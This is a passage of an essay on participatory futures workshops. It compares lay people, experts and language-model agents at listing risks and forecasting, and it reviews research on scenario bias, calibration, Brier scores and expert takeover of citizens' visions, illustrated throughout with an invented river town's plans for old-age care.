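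Some of the gap may come from the tasks. The news survey directed writers towards harm to the news, where electricity doesn't come to mind. But in Fröhling and colleagues' interviews, seven specialists in fields such as child-computer interaction, bioethics and palliative care read the lists and added 19 risks of their own. These included waste from discarded toys, and the risk that a child might tell a toy about being abused and no adult would ever find out. Unlike the lay people, the specialists had a list to react to. Lay people might also have done better with a second try, as the students listing their aims did.

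### When machines write longer lists

For the toy, the griefbot and the death app, the agents found more distinct risks than either group of people without AI help, even though they ran on a small, cheap model. When Fröhling and colleagues put GPT-5 through the same procedure, it produced about 50% more consequences, and far stronger models have appeared since. A town that only wanted a list of risks could now generate one for a few cents without holding a workshop.

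But the agents are an extreme case of the problem with expert panels. Across the 30 runs, the mix of categories hardly changed, with an average similarity above 0.95. New risks kept appearing for about 20 runs and then mostly stopped. Giving the agents different attitudes changed how many risks and benefits they listed, but they listed no environmental risks for any of the four products. Fröhling and colleagues tried two other models, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, whose output almost never mentioned the environment either.

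A better prompt could fix the missing category, because anyone who knows that it is missing can ask for it. But a model couldn't supply the fact that a retired caretaker has the only key to the flood gate, because nobody has ever written it down. The river town therefore compares its residents' seven additional matters with both the specialists' list and a list from a language model. The model's list would probably include shame about asking for help and the carers' unpaid hours, which are a familiar complaint in many countries. If so, the residents' claim to have widened the range would be weaker on those points. That might leave the key and one or two other local facts, which a scenario about the town's future needs and a general list of risks wouldn't contain.

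### Topics and viewpoints

All the counts so far measure variety by the number of topics, so they don't record any differences in what people think about the same topic.

Two participants in Mun and colleagues' survey chose grocery shopping as the task that AI would change most. Both thought it could improve people's diets, and both saw that without it people would have to keep doing their own shopping. One thought that nobody should develop it, because without it people would have to go out and "interact in society". The other wanted it, but granted that without it people might learn more about their own diet. The second answer adds nothing to a count of topics, but a council deciding whether to replace the last grocer with a delivery service would want both answers.

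Asking lay people doesn't guarantee this kind of variety either. Kieslich and colleagues asked their writers whether a duty to label AI-made content would change the stories they had told. Among the consumers, 39% thought it would be highly effective and 15% thought it would do nothing. The content creators were more divided, with 34% thinking it would be highly effective and 29% thinking it would do nothing. Those who would have to apply the labels, or could see how to avoid them, had more reason to disagree. The consumers were also a fairly uniform group. Most were white, 21 of the 35 had a degree, and their average age was 30.

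Agents can imitate disagreement, as the "alarmed" and "enthusiastic" ones did, but the researchers chose those attitudes in advance. The result doesn't show how many people in a town are alarmed, or what they would give up to avoid what alarms them.

To measure viewpoints in the invented town, each person answers two written questions about each of the 11 matters that specialists and residents both raised: "Who would be better or worse off?" and "Should the town want this?" On "Relatives look after more people at home", all six specialists answer that the care budget benefits and that the town should encourage it. The residents split between those who want relatives to get a wage and those who think no one should have to look after a parent. The residents got no credit for this matter in the 35%, because it was already on the specialists' list.

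Suppose six specialists disagree among themselves about 3 of the 11 matters and 24 residents disagree about 8. Some of that difference arises simply because there are more residents. If one person in ten holds a minority view, a group of six has a 47% chance of including someone who does, and a group of 24 has a 92% chance. The organisers therefore draw six residents at random, count the matters on which those six disagree, and repeat this a few hundred times. They compare the average count, rather than the 8, with the specialists' 3.

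## Attaching probabilities and checking calibration

The river town's council now knows which matters its residents raised and the specialists missed, but not how likely any of the six scenarios is. The facilitators kept probabilities out of both Saturday sessions because they suspected that people who have just pictured a future in detail will overrate its chances. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and mostly confirmed it, but they have rarely tested it in workshops.

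### Why a fuller story feels likelier

The story of Ines and Jonas comes true only if few of the sixty care workers move into home care, the housing association starts its rent discount, and tenants take it up. If each of these has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, multiplying the chances, as for the pharmacy van, gives about a 22% chance of all three.

A reader who hears only that a housing association will pay tenants to help their neighbours may find the idea odd and give it a 10% chance. After reading a longer story that includes a closed care home and empty top-floor flats, the same reader may raise the estimate to 30%, although the longer story can't be more likely than the claim alone.

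In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, who had been active against discrimination as a student. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, though still under 1%. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more likely. Each analyst saw only one version,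 just as people usually read a scenario without the simpler claim beside it.

Imagining an event can have a similar effect even without extra detail. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter's victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined Ford's (Carroll, 1978). *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) cites later work by Derek Koehler, one of its co-authors, for the general rule that people who imagine or explain an event become more convinced that it will occur.

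Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter studied the question outside the laboratory in 1982. They told some householders about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 47% of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest. The experiment measured what people did, not what they thought probable, and imagining cable television may simply have made them want it. Wanting an outcome and thinking it probable are even harder to separate in a future workshop, because the participants picture what they want.

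### Four answers that add up to 140%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For one chapter, he had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy, much as consultants do with managers. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post on that chapter, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate as well as incoherent.

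Tetlock thought that once people follow a particular story (Quebec secedes, the Maritimes stay close to Ontario, Alberta makes overtures to the United States), they find it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind. This did the most harm to the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, when they were forecasting in their own field. His "hedgehogs", who fit everything into one theory, dismissed the odd scenarios, and their forecasts suffered less. This is discouraging for future workshops, which spend hours teaching people not to dismiss such scenarios.

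In the invented town, the council asks whether relatives, public services, private firms or anyone else will provide the most hours of care for old people in 2040. Two weeks after the second Saturday, it posts each resident four slips on four different days, each asking for the probability that one of these providers will come first. The average probabilities add up to 1.40 instead of 1, because each slip reminds people of a scenario they have read. Before the residents met Jonas, they would probably have given "anyone else" a very low probability.

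The council rescales the answers by dividing each by 1.40.

| Provider | Judged separately | Rescaled | Brier score if this one comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Public services | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Private firms | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Anyone else | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.00 | |

The Brier score in the last column is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that came true and 0 for the others. If relatives provide the most hours, the score is (0.32 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.21² + 0.21², or about 0.61. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2, for someone who was certain of the wrong answer. Some authors halve this sum for yes/no questions, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

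Someone who knew nothing could give each provider 0.25 and would score 0.75 whatever happened. The residents beat that score only if relatives come first. If their rescaled probabilities were exactly right, their expected score would be 0.74, which is hardly better.

Rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it doesn't remove the distortion the stories introduced. Suppose the residents had answered before the first Saturday and given relatives 0.60, public services 0.20 and the other two 0.10 each. That would have been a natural answer, since relatives do most of the work in 2027. If they still do in 2040, the earlier forecast scores 0.22 and the later one 0.61, where lower is better. Dividing by 1.40 reduces all four answers by the same proportion, regardless of which ones the stories had inflated.

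It would be better to put all four providers on one sheet and give each resident 20 counters, each worth 5%, to spread among them, so that the answers have to add up to 100%. Before anyone picks up a counter, the facilitators also ask who provides the most hours now and who did ten years ago.

### What 45 minutes of training did

Tetlock's exercise made forecasts worse, but a much larger experiment he also took part in had a different result. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes what the winning group did in the first two years.

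The group recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. They gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012, and could change them until the question closed, which took about three months on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training and to different ways of working. In the first year, 1,593 people answered by survey. The rest traded on a prediction market, and Mellers and colleagues leave the market out of their results.

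Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. A third group had no training.

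The volunteers worked alone, alone with sight of how others had answered, or in online teams of up to 25. These are the average Brier scores for the first year, by how long a question had been open:

| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
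| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. Both differences were too large to be likely by chance. Averaged over all nine cells, the scores were about 0.36 without training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training (lower is better). The gain from scenario training was largest in the first week and had mostly disappeared by the last, when teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. The researchers dropped scenario training for the second year.

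This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can help forecasters, but it is limited. The participants didn't write stories. The course also taught the rule that Tetlock's experts had broken, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of imagining more futures. For future workshops, it shows at most that scenario thinking needn't harm forecasts if people learn the arithmetic at the same time.

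Working in teams helped at least as much as training. Teams forecast better than people who worked alone, although the researchers had expected that they might suffer from groupthink. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasoning to each other, and those who commented more forecast better. They were also told to keep up standards of evidence and criticise each other constructively, whereas participants in the fantasy phase of a future workshop may not criticise ideas.

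Calibration accounts for only part of a Brier score. If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.42, but these forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster gives 60 of the events a 10% chance and the other 40 a 60% chance. If 6 of the first group and 24 of the second happen, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.30. The difference comes from what Mellers and colleagues call resolution, the skill of telling likely events from unlikely ones.

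Training improved both calibration and resolution. All groups were somewhat overconfident, most of all when they were certain. Early in a question's forecasting period, events that forecasters called 100% certain happened only about 70% of the time. In the last fifth of the period, they happened about 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people not updating their forecasts.

In the second year, the researchers put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters into separate teams and called them superforecasters. In the last week of a question, the superforecasters scored 0.07, against 0.26 for untrained people working alone. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while most others made fewer than two. A town can't get its residents to give that much attention to questions about 2040.

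Even a good forecasting method can fail on a single question. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and then lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on that question than untrained people working alone, scoring 1.44 against 1.31 (lower is better).

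### Best cases and worst cases

The people who will estimate probabilities for the river town won't have written the scenarios, but will get them in the post with some statistics. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested whether getting scenarios along with statistics helps.

The participants were 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each saw charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets and forecast demand for the next week. One group had only the charts. Another also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for every product, and a third read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described favourable reviews and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

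The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best possible forecast was always 125.

| Forecasts by | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| Commercial forecasting software | 10.7 |
| Students with charts only | 16.9 |
| Students with strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Students with weak scenarios | 24.3 |

All the students gave too much weight to the last week on the chart, and those who had scenarios did so more. If demand had just dropped, the supplier dispute seemed to explain the drop, and the good reviews no longer seemed to count. Seeing both sides didn't make the students more balanced, because they believed the side that matched the latest movement. The scenarios didn't reduce their overconfidence either, yet students who had them rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

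The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because a formula generated the numbers and nothing in the scenarios could have helped predict them. A real scenario may contain a fact the chart doesn't, such as the caretaker's key. But the result is a clear warning for the river town. If the home-care service happens to hire five people in the month when the forecasters read the six scenarios, the forecasters may well believe the cheerful ones.

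Whether people write the scenarios themselves seems to affect their confidence. Reviewing earlier experiments, Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that people who were given several scenarios became more confident in their predictions, while people who wrote their own became less confident. Writing alternative scenarios improved accuracy in one study, reduced it in another and made no difference in others.

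In their own first experiment, they asked students to write about how they would finish an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The realistic accounts looked much like the best cases. Those who wrote a worst case included about six problems on average, but their predicted finishing times were as early as everyone else's. On average, the students expected to finish more than a day before the deadline and finished almost exactly on it. None of the 75 expected to miss it, but 15 did.

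The students disregarded their own worst cases because they found them implausible. In a later experiment, people took pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long somebody else would take. This suggests that the residents aren't the best people to put a probability on the town's plan, such as the rota of evening sitters. The residents of the next town along the river might do it better if they had the same facts.

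### Asking for surprises

Some organisers worry that scenarios are too tame, which is a different problem from inflated probabilities. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing a single word. The 264 participants, recruited online, all had a degree or similar qualification. They saw diagrams of causes that might raise or lower deaths from COVID-19 in England in February 2022 and the median UK house price in August 2022. After seeing the August 2021 figure for each, they gave a high and a low value. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones.

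The median house price in August 2021 was £264,244. With a simple diagram, the average low and high estimates were:

| Word in the question | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £233,000 | £299,000 |
| Plausible | £216,000 | £316,000 |
| Surprising | £192,000 | £366,000 |

"Surprising" also produced the widest ranges for deaths, though partly because a few people gave enormous estimates. The ranges for "plausible" and "probable" differed a little for house prices but not reliably for deaths. Showing people a more complicated diagram made no difference.

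As noted earlier, a story can be plausible without being probable, but this result shows that many people don't use the words that way when they have to give a number. A facilitator who asks for "extreme but plausible" futures, as the standard scenario method does, probably gets futures that people think fairly likely.

Derbyshire and colleagues didn't check which estimates came closest to the truth. A wider range is more likely to include the right figure, but it can be too wide to be useful, like one from nothing to a million pounds. The word "surprising" therefore works well for collecting possibilities but poorly for judging them. On the second Saturday, the river town asks what would surprise people about the river, but it leaves the word off the sheet with the counters.

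### Lay people against experts

On the evidence so far, lay people don't forecast better than experts, and Jungk never claimed that they did. The clearest comparison comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, questioned 169 subject experts and superforecasters, as well as a sample of educated members of the public. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had an outcome by 2025, which concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and progress in artificial intelligence.

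The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament. Experts and superforecasters scored almost the same. Part of the public's gap may come from the tournament's design. The organisers wanted to see whether participants could persuade each other, so participants could learn from other people's arguments.

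But individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Old-age care probably changes slowly too, and a no-change rule would predict that relatives in the river town will still be doing most of the caring in 2040. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, by about one standard deviation. That is a reason to collect 24 separate answers from the residents rather than one agreed by the group.

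Every group did badly at forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. Subject experts had given AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given them 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

People without credentials can forecast well in other settings. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The combined forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some important areas. Many such platforms let anyone take part. Unlike residents at a workshop, though, people who stay on these platforms enjoy forecasting and regularly find out how wrong they were.

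A larger comparison began in June 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to run for three years. It collects forecasts about AI from over 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public sample had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the sample is weighted to resemble the country. In the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median forecast for the share of American ride-hailing trips made by driverless cars by the end of 2030 was 20% among experts, 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters.

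The Institute intends to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve, but it doesn't appear to have published any scores yet. Events have made at least one forecast out of date. In late summer 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave it 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

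It took about a year. OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. A forecast of 10% for a yes/no event that happens scores 1.62. All three groups gave about the same figure, so the case shows a large shared error and doesn't favour any of them.

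Some panelists had given low probabilities because they were forecasting the award of the prize, which the rules allow no sooner than two years after publication, while others were forecasting the proof itself. Experts can misread a question as easily as residents can, and a score means little if half the group answered a different question.

Another LEAP question resolves at the end of 2026. In April and May the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in skilled human time, that any AI model would complete with 80% success by then. The best result at the time was an hour and a half, on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published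 a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. In November it reported that publicly available models manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set, though at 50% success. All three medians are probably much too low, the public's by slightly more than the others.

These questions are about technology, which most people know only as users. A woman who calls the town's home-care service every week might have an advantage in predicting whether it will still take new clients next spring, but none of these comparisons tested questions of that kind.

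### Scoring what lay people write

None of the studies above scored forecasts from a facilitated lay workshop. The closest is *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019) by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study that had directly examined how writing scenarios relates to forecasting social and political events.

In early December 2015, researchers asked 40 final-year undergraduates at a Turkish university to imagine that their government had banned all Syrian refugees from entering the country. The students learned a simple brainstorming technique and read some background. Each then worked alone for up to 110 minutes, writing scenarios of what might follow within six months. The government made that decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could see what actually followed.

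The students wrote 135 scenarios. Nobody had asked them for forecasts, but the researchers found 176 in their first scenarios, and 35 of the 40 students had made at least one. Six months later, 44% of the forecasts had come true. Students who made more forecasts were no more or less accurate than the others. Wicke and colleagues concluded that brainstorming is a reasonable way to make forecasts about a humanitarian crisis.

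The figure of 44% can't support that conclusion. The study had no comparison group of experts, or of students who hadn't written scenarios, and the students gave no probabilities. Someone who knew the hit rate in advance and gave every statement 44% would get a Brier score of 0.49, barely better than the 0.50 from giving each one 50%. The hit rate also depends on how hard the statements were, and 78% of them were general. One student wrote that "There are other countries which help Syria", which was already true. Another wrote that the ban might affect the unemployment rate, without saying in which direction. Wicke and colleagues also counted a forecast as wrong if they found no report of the event in a reliable source, so they may have missed some that came true.

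The study shows that stories by lay people contain many checkable claims, though few are precise. The story of Ines has at least four: the home closes by 2031, the home-care service turns new clients away, the association starts a discount in 2036, and the discount is 90 euros.

The river town could ask residents for probabilities on matters that will be settled within a year, which Wicke and colleagues didn't do. To check calibration, it would need about 80 events that residents rate at 70%, enough to tell whether such events happen 70% of the time or only 60%. With 20 such events, about 14 should happen if the group is perfectly calibrated, but chance alone could plausibly produce any number from 10 to 18. Having 24 residents answer the same questions doesn't help much, because if the only bus company goes bankrupt, everyone who expected an evening bus will be wrong at once.

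The council settles for 20 questions and asks the six specialists the same ones. It also scores a third set of answers, which a librarian wrote by assuming that nothing will change.

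## Judging whether the scenarios are useful

Within a year, the 20 questions will give the river town some idea of how well its residents estimate probabilities. They won't show whether the six scenarios were worth writing, because the scenarios weren't meant as predictions. The council has spent at least €4,000 on facilitators for the two Saturdays, and someone on the finance committee will ask what the town got for the money.

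### Four kinds of usefulness

People may call a scenario useful because it changed a decision, exposed a weakness in a plan, taught its writers something, or showed an institution what people value. A workshop can achieve any of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| What the scenarios did | In the river town | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a decision | The council pays for an evening bus instead of a second day centre | The council's intentions, written down before anyone reads the scenarios, and its decision afterwards |
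| Tested a plan | The rota of evening sitters collapses in the scenario where carers can't afford to live in the town | A weakness the planners hadn't listed, and a change to the plan |
| Taught participants something | A woman who had never contacted the council applies for one of its grants | The same questions before the workshop and a year later, for participants and for similar people who didn't take part |
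| Showed an institution what people value | The care department learns that loneliness troubles residents more than cost | Officials' guesses about residents' priorities, written before they see the votes |

The council has to collect much of this evidence before anyone reads a scenario, because an official who comes to support the evening bus after reading one may sincerely believe she always did.

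The officials' guesses are easy to score. Suppose the care department expects residents to put cost first, followed by families on their own, carers who come and go, getting about, loneliness, forms, language and the river. In the critique phase, families got the most dots, followed by carers, loneliness, cost, forms, getting about, the river and language. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders:

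r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The value of r is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 22, so r is 1 − 132/504, or about 0.74. The department already knew most of what it could learn from the dots. Its largest error was ranking cost three places too high.

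### Scenarios as an aid to decisions

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports finding only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all done with students. Phadnis and colleagues ran three of their own at American transport agencies: a state department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each agency invited shippers, hauliers, planners and other experts to advise it on investments for the next 30 years, such as highways and rail lines.

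In the first two experiments, the experts first answered online whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios and sent them a brochure describing it. At the workshop, the experts met in groups by scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. Each expert spread 100 points over the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful, then answered the original questions again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to each other, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

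At the port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements between the first and last questionnaires, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. Experts who had been certain at the start were about half as likely as the average to change their judgement. The direction of change depended on the scenario. After the morning session, 63% of changed judgements were more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 69% were less favourable when it had found the investment wasteful. This pattern is partly circular, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful, but it still suggests that a council should never read just one scenario.

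The federal agency's experiment tested whether scenarios make people prefer to keep their options open. Its 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. The experts chose specific projects in 65% of cases before the workshop and 50% after it. The share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

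None of the experiments had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of discussion with colleagues might have changed as many minds without any scenarios. The federal questionnaire also included notes on which strategies were more flexible, so experts who had spent the day hearing about different futures could probably guess the prudent answer. The experts also weren't accountable for their advice.

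*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared how scenarios and forecasts affect decisions. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several aims and a great deal of uncertainty, using a decision support tool that gave some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which performed well over the whole range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

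This is good evidence that scenarios lead to different decisions than forecasts do, but not necessarily to better ones. A robust strategy often gives up some benefit in the likeliest future to avoid disaster in an unlikely one. That is probably sensible for a care home beside a river, but less so for a bus timetable that the council can change every year.

Neither study used scenarios written by lay people. The transport experts received detailed narratives with charts and a custom-made video, and Phadnis and colleagues suspect that scenarios have to be highly elaborate to influence senior executives. A one-page scenario about Ines and the support stockings may have little influence on a finance officer who has run the care budget for twenty years.

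The points and vetoes would work with any scenario, however. The river town's councillors could apply them to four projects in all six scenarios. They might find that the evening bus is useful in five scenarios and wasteful in none, while a day centre on the river bank is wasteful in the two with serious floods. This would help them compare the projects without deciding how likely any scenario is.

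### What became of citizens' visions in Europe

The European Union has paid for several attempts to turn lay people's ideas about the future into policy. In one of them, CIVISTI, citizens of seven countries wrote 69 visions of the future in 2009. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, experts and interest groups then converted the visions into possible priorities for research programmes, and the citizens checked the result.

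CIMULACT, which the Danish Board of Technology coordinated from 2015 to 2018, was much larger. More than 1,000 citizens in 30 countries wrote 179 visions, and experts extracted 26 social needs from them. Over a hundred citizens, experts and interest group representatives used these to draft 48 research topics. The topics were then revised through further meetings and an online consultation with 3,400 participants. Finally, European Commission officials and experts merged similar topics, leaving 46, and selected 23 of them.

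In *But do they deliver?* (2018), Rosa, Gudowsky and Warnke examined whether the exercise was worth the effort by comparing the 46 CIMULACT topics with 16 expert foresight reports that also aimed to inform EU research policy. For each topic, they counted how many reports mentioned it and scored how closely the relevant passages matched it. Multiplying the two gave a percentage, and no topic reached 50%. Personalised health care, for instance, appeared in 12 of the 16 reports but scored only 34%. Both the topic and the reports called for research on devices that monitor health, but the topic also proposed teaching doctors some social psychology and patients digital skills, which the reports rarely mentioned.

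Rosa and colleagues conclude that citizens contribute something distinct. They acknowledge that they helped to design and run CIMULACT, and their measure makes low scores likely. If half the reports mention a topic and match it fairly well (2 out of 3), the topic scores only 33%. They also didn't compare the expert reports with each other, so we don't know whether two groups of experts would have agreed any more closely. Experts had worked on the topics at several stages, so the topics weren't purely the citizens' own. The comparison stops at the list of topics and doesn't follow any of them into a funding decision.

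Repo and Matschoss (2019), in *Considering expert takeovers in citizen involvement processes*, examined those later stages. They use "expert takeover" to mean that experts redirect the results towards their own priorities while still claiming legitimacy from the citizens. Their case is CASI, a sustainability project that used the CIVISTI method in 12 countries. In 2015, 230 citizens wrote 50 visions, and 22 experts spent two days in Copenhagen choosing 27 of them to turn into research priorities.

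The experts selected 85% of the visions about energy, 75% of those about food and 73% of those about public transport. They selected only 38% of those about education, 37% of those about society and 33% of those about working time. They then ranked the 27 priorities by importance, and 184 people, mostly the original citizens, did the same.

| Research priority | Experts' rank | Citizens' rank |
|---|---|---|
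| Better electricity transmission for renewable energy | 1 | 12 |
| Business models for a sustainable energy economy | 2 | 18 |
| Holistic education for a sustainable future | 4 | 2 |
| Sustainable construction of buildings | 14 | 4 |
| Local and regional farming, distribution and consumption | 19 | 1 |
| More green in cities | 26 | 8 |

The rank correlation between the experts' and the citizens' complete lists was 0.145, which is small enough to be due to chance. Nobody asked the experts to guess the citizens' order, so this shows that the two groups wanted different things, not that the experts misjudged what citizens wanted.

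The experts may also have passed over the social visions because their job was to write research priorities, which is easier to do for a power grid than for a more respectful society. The citizens thought the priorities reflected their visions fairly well, with an average of 3.5 on a scale where 3 meant to a moderate degree and 4 to a large degree. Any takeover by the experts therefore happened mainly in the choosing and ranking, and hardly at all in the rewriting. Repo and Matschoss recommend reporting both rankings. Anyone who argues for the experts' top priority should mention that citizens ranked it twelfth.

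The organisers had influenced the visions even earlier, through the magazines they sent participants beforehand. *Citizen visions for European futures* (Repo and Matschoss, 2018) used software to sort all 298 visions from CIVISTI, CASI and CIMULACT by the words they contained. One broad theme, the development of society with an emphasis on education, dominated all three projects. Each project also had a theme largely its own, which matched its magazine. In CASI, whose magazine stressed the environment, innovation and the circular economy, that theme was local production. The match is less surprising because the software was set to find four themes, partly so that one could emerge for each project. Even so, the match is a good reason for the river town to have kept its briefing to a page.

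### Results in the town hall

A town council ought to find it easier than Brussels to act on people's visions, because it is closer to the people who write them. Trowbridge (2024), in *Democratising Futures, Reinvigorating Democracy?*, a Cardiff University study, followed three European municipalities between November 2021 and May 2023. Residents interviewed each other about their experiences of local democracy and used the stories to map possible futures. Groups of residents and others then built visions with collages, photographs and building blocks, and worked out what would have to change now.

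All three municipalities used the results to some extent, mostly in pilot projects within the same research programme. In some cases the results also informed neighbourhood priorities and development strategies, or discussions with other residents. Staff also used them in a team-building exercise, which the residents probably did not intend.

The staff also described what stopped them from using the findings. One said that acting on them often took a lot of political initiative and that drastic changes were risky with elections coming. Others mentioned politicians who lacked openness, and colleagues who trusted statistics and opinion polls because these took less time and seemed less biased. One admitted to lacking the "experience and understanding of how to use the findings". Staff in two of the three municipalities thought such gaps in skill and knowledge affected the whole organisation.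 Nobody in these town halls replaced the residents' priorities with their own, as happens in expert takeover, but many didn't know how to use a collage.

Trowbridge's evidence about use comes largely from questionnaires that the municipalities' own teams filled in, so it can't show whether any decision would have been different without the workshops. It does answer the objection that such exercises are always for show. Trowbridge borrows the term "participation-washing" for consulting citizens on matters that are unimportant or already settled. These municipalities seem to have wanted to use the results, and the most experienced one made a point of telling residents when it couldn't carry out an idea immediately.

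### Who should do what

A council can use a scenario more easily if it comes with a proposal that someone can act on. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) tested a quick way to get such proposals from scenarios. They gave 40 people in the United States some of the stories GPT-4 had written earlier about harm from the use of AI in news. For each story, participants named up to four people or organisations that could prevent the harm, and what each should do.

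After merging duplicates, the researchers had 228 combinations of 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Another 86 people rated these for agreement and priority.

| Actor | Share of all suggestions | Share of the five top-priority suggestions for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

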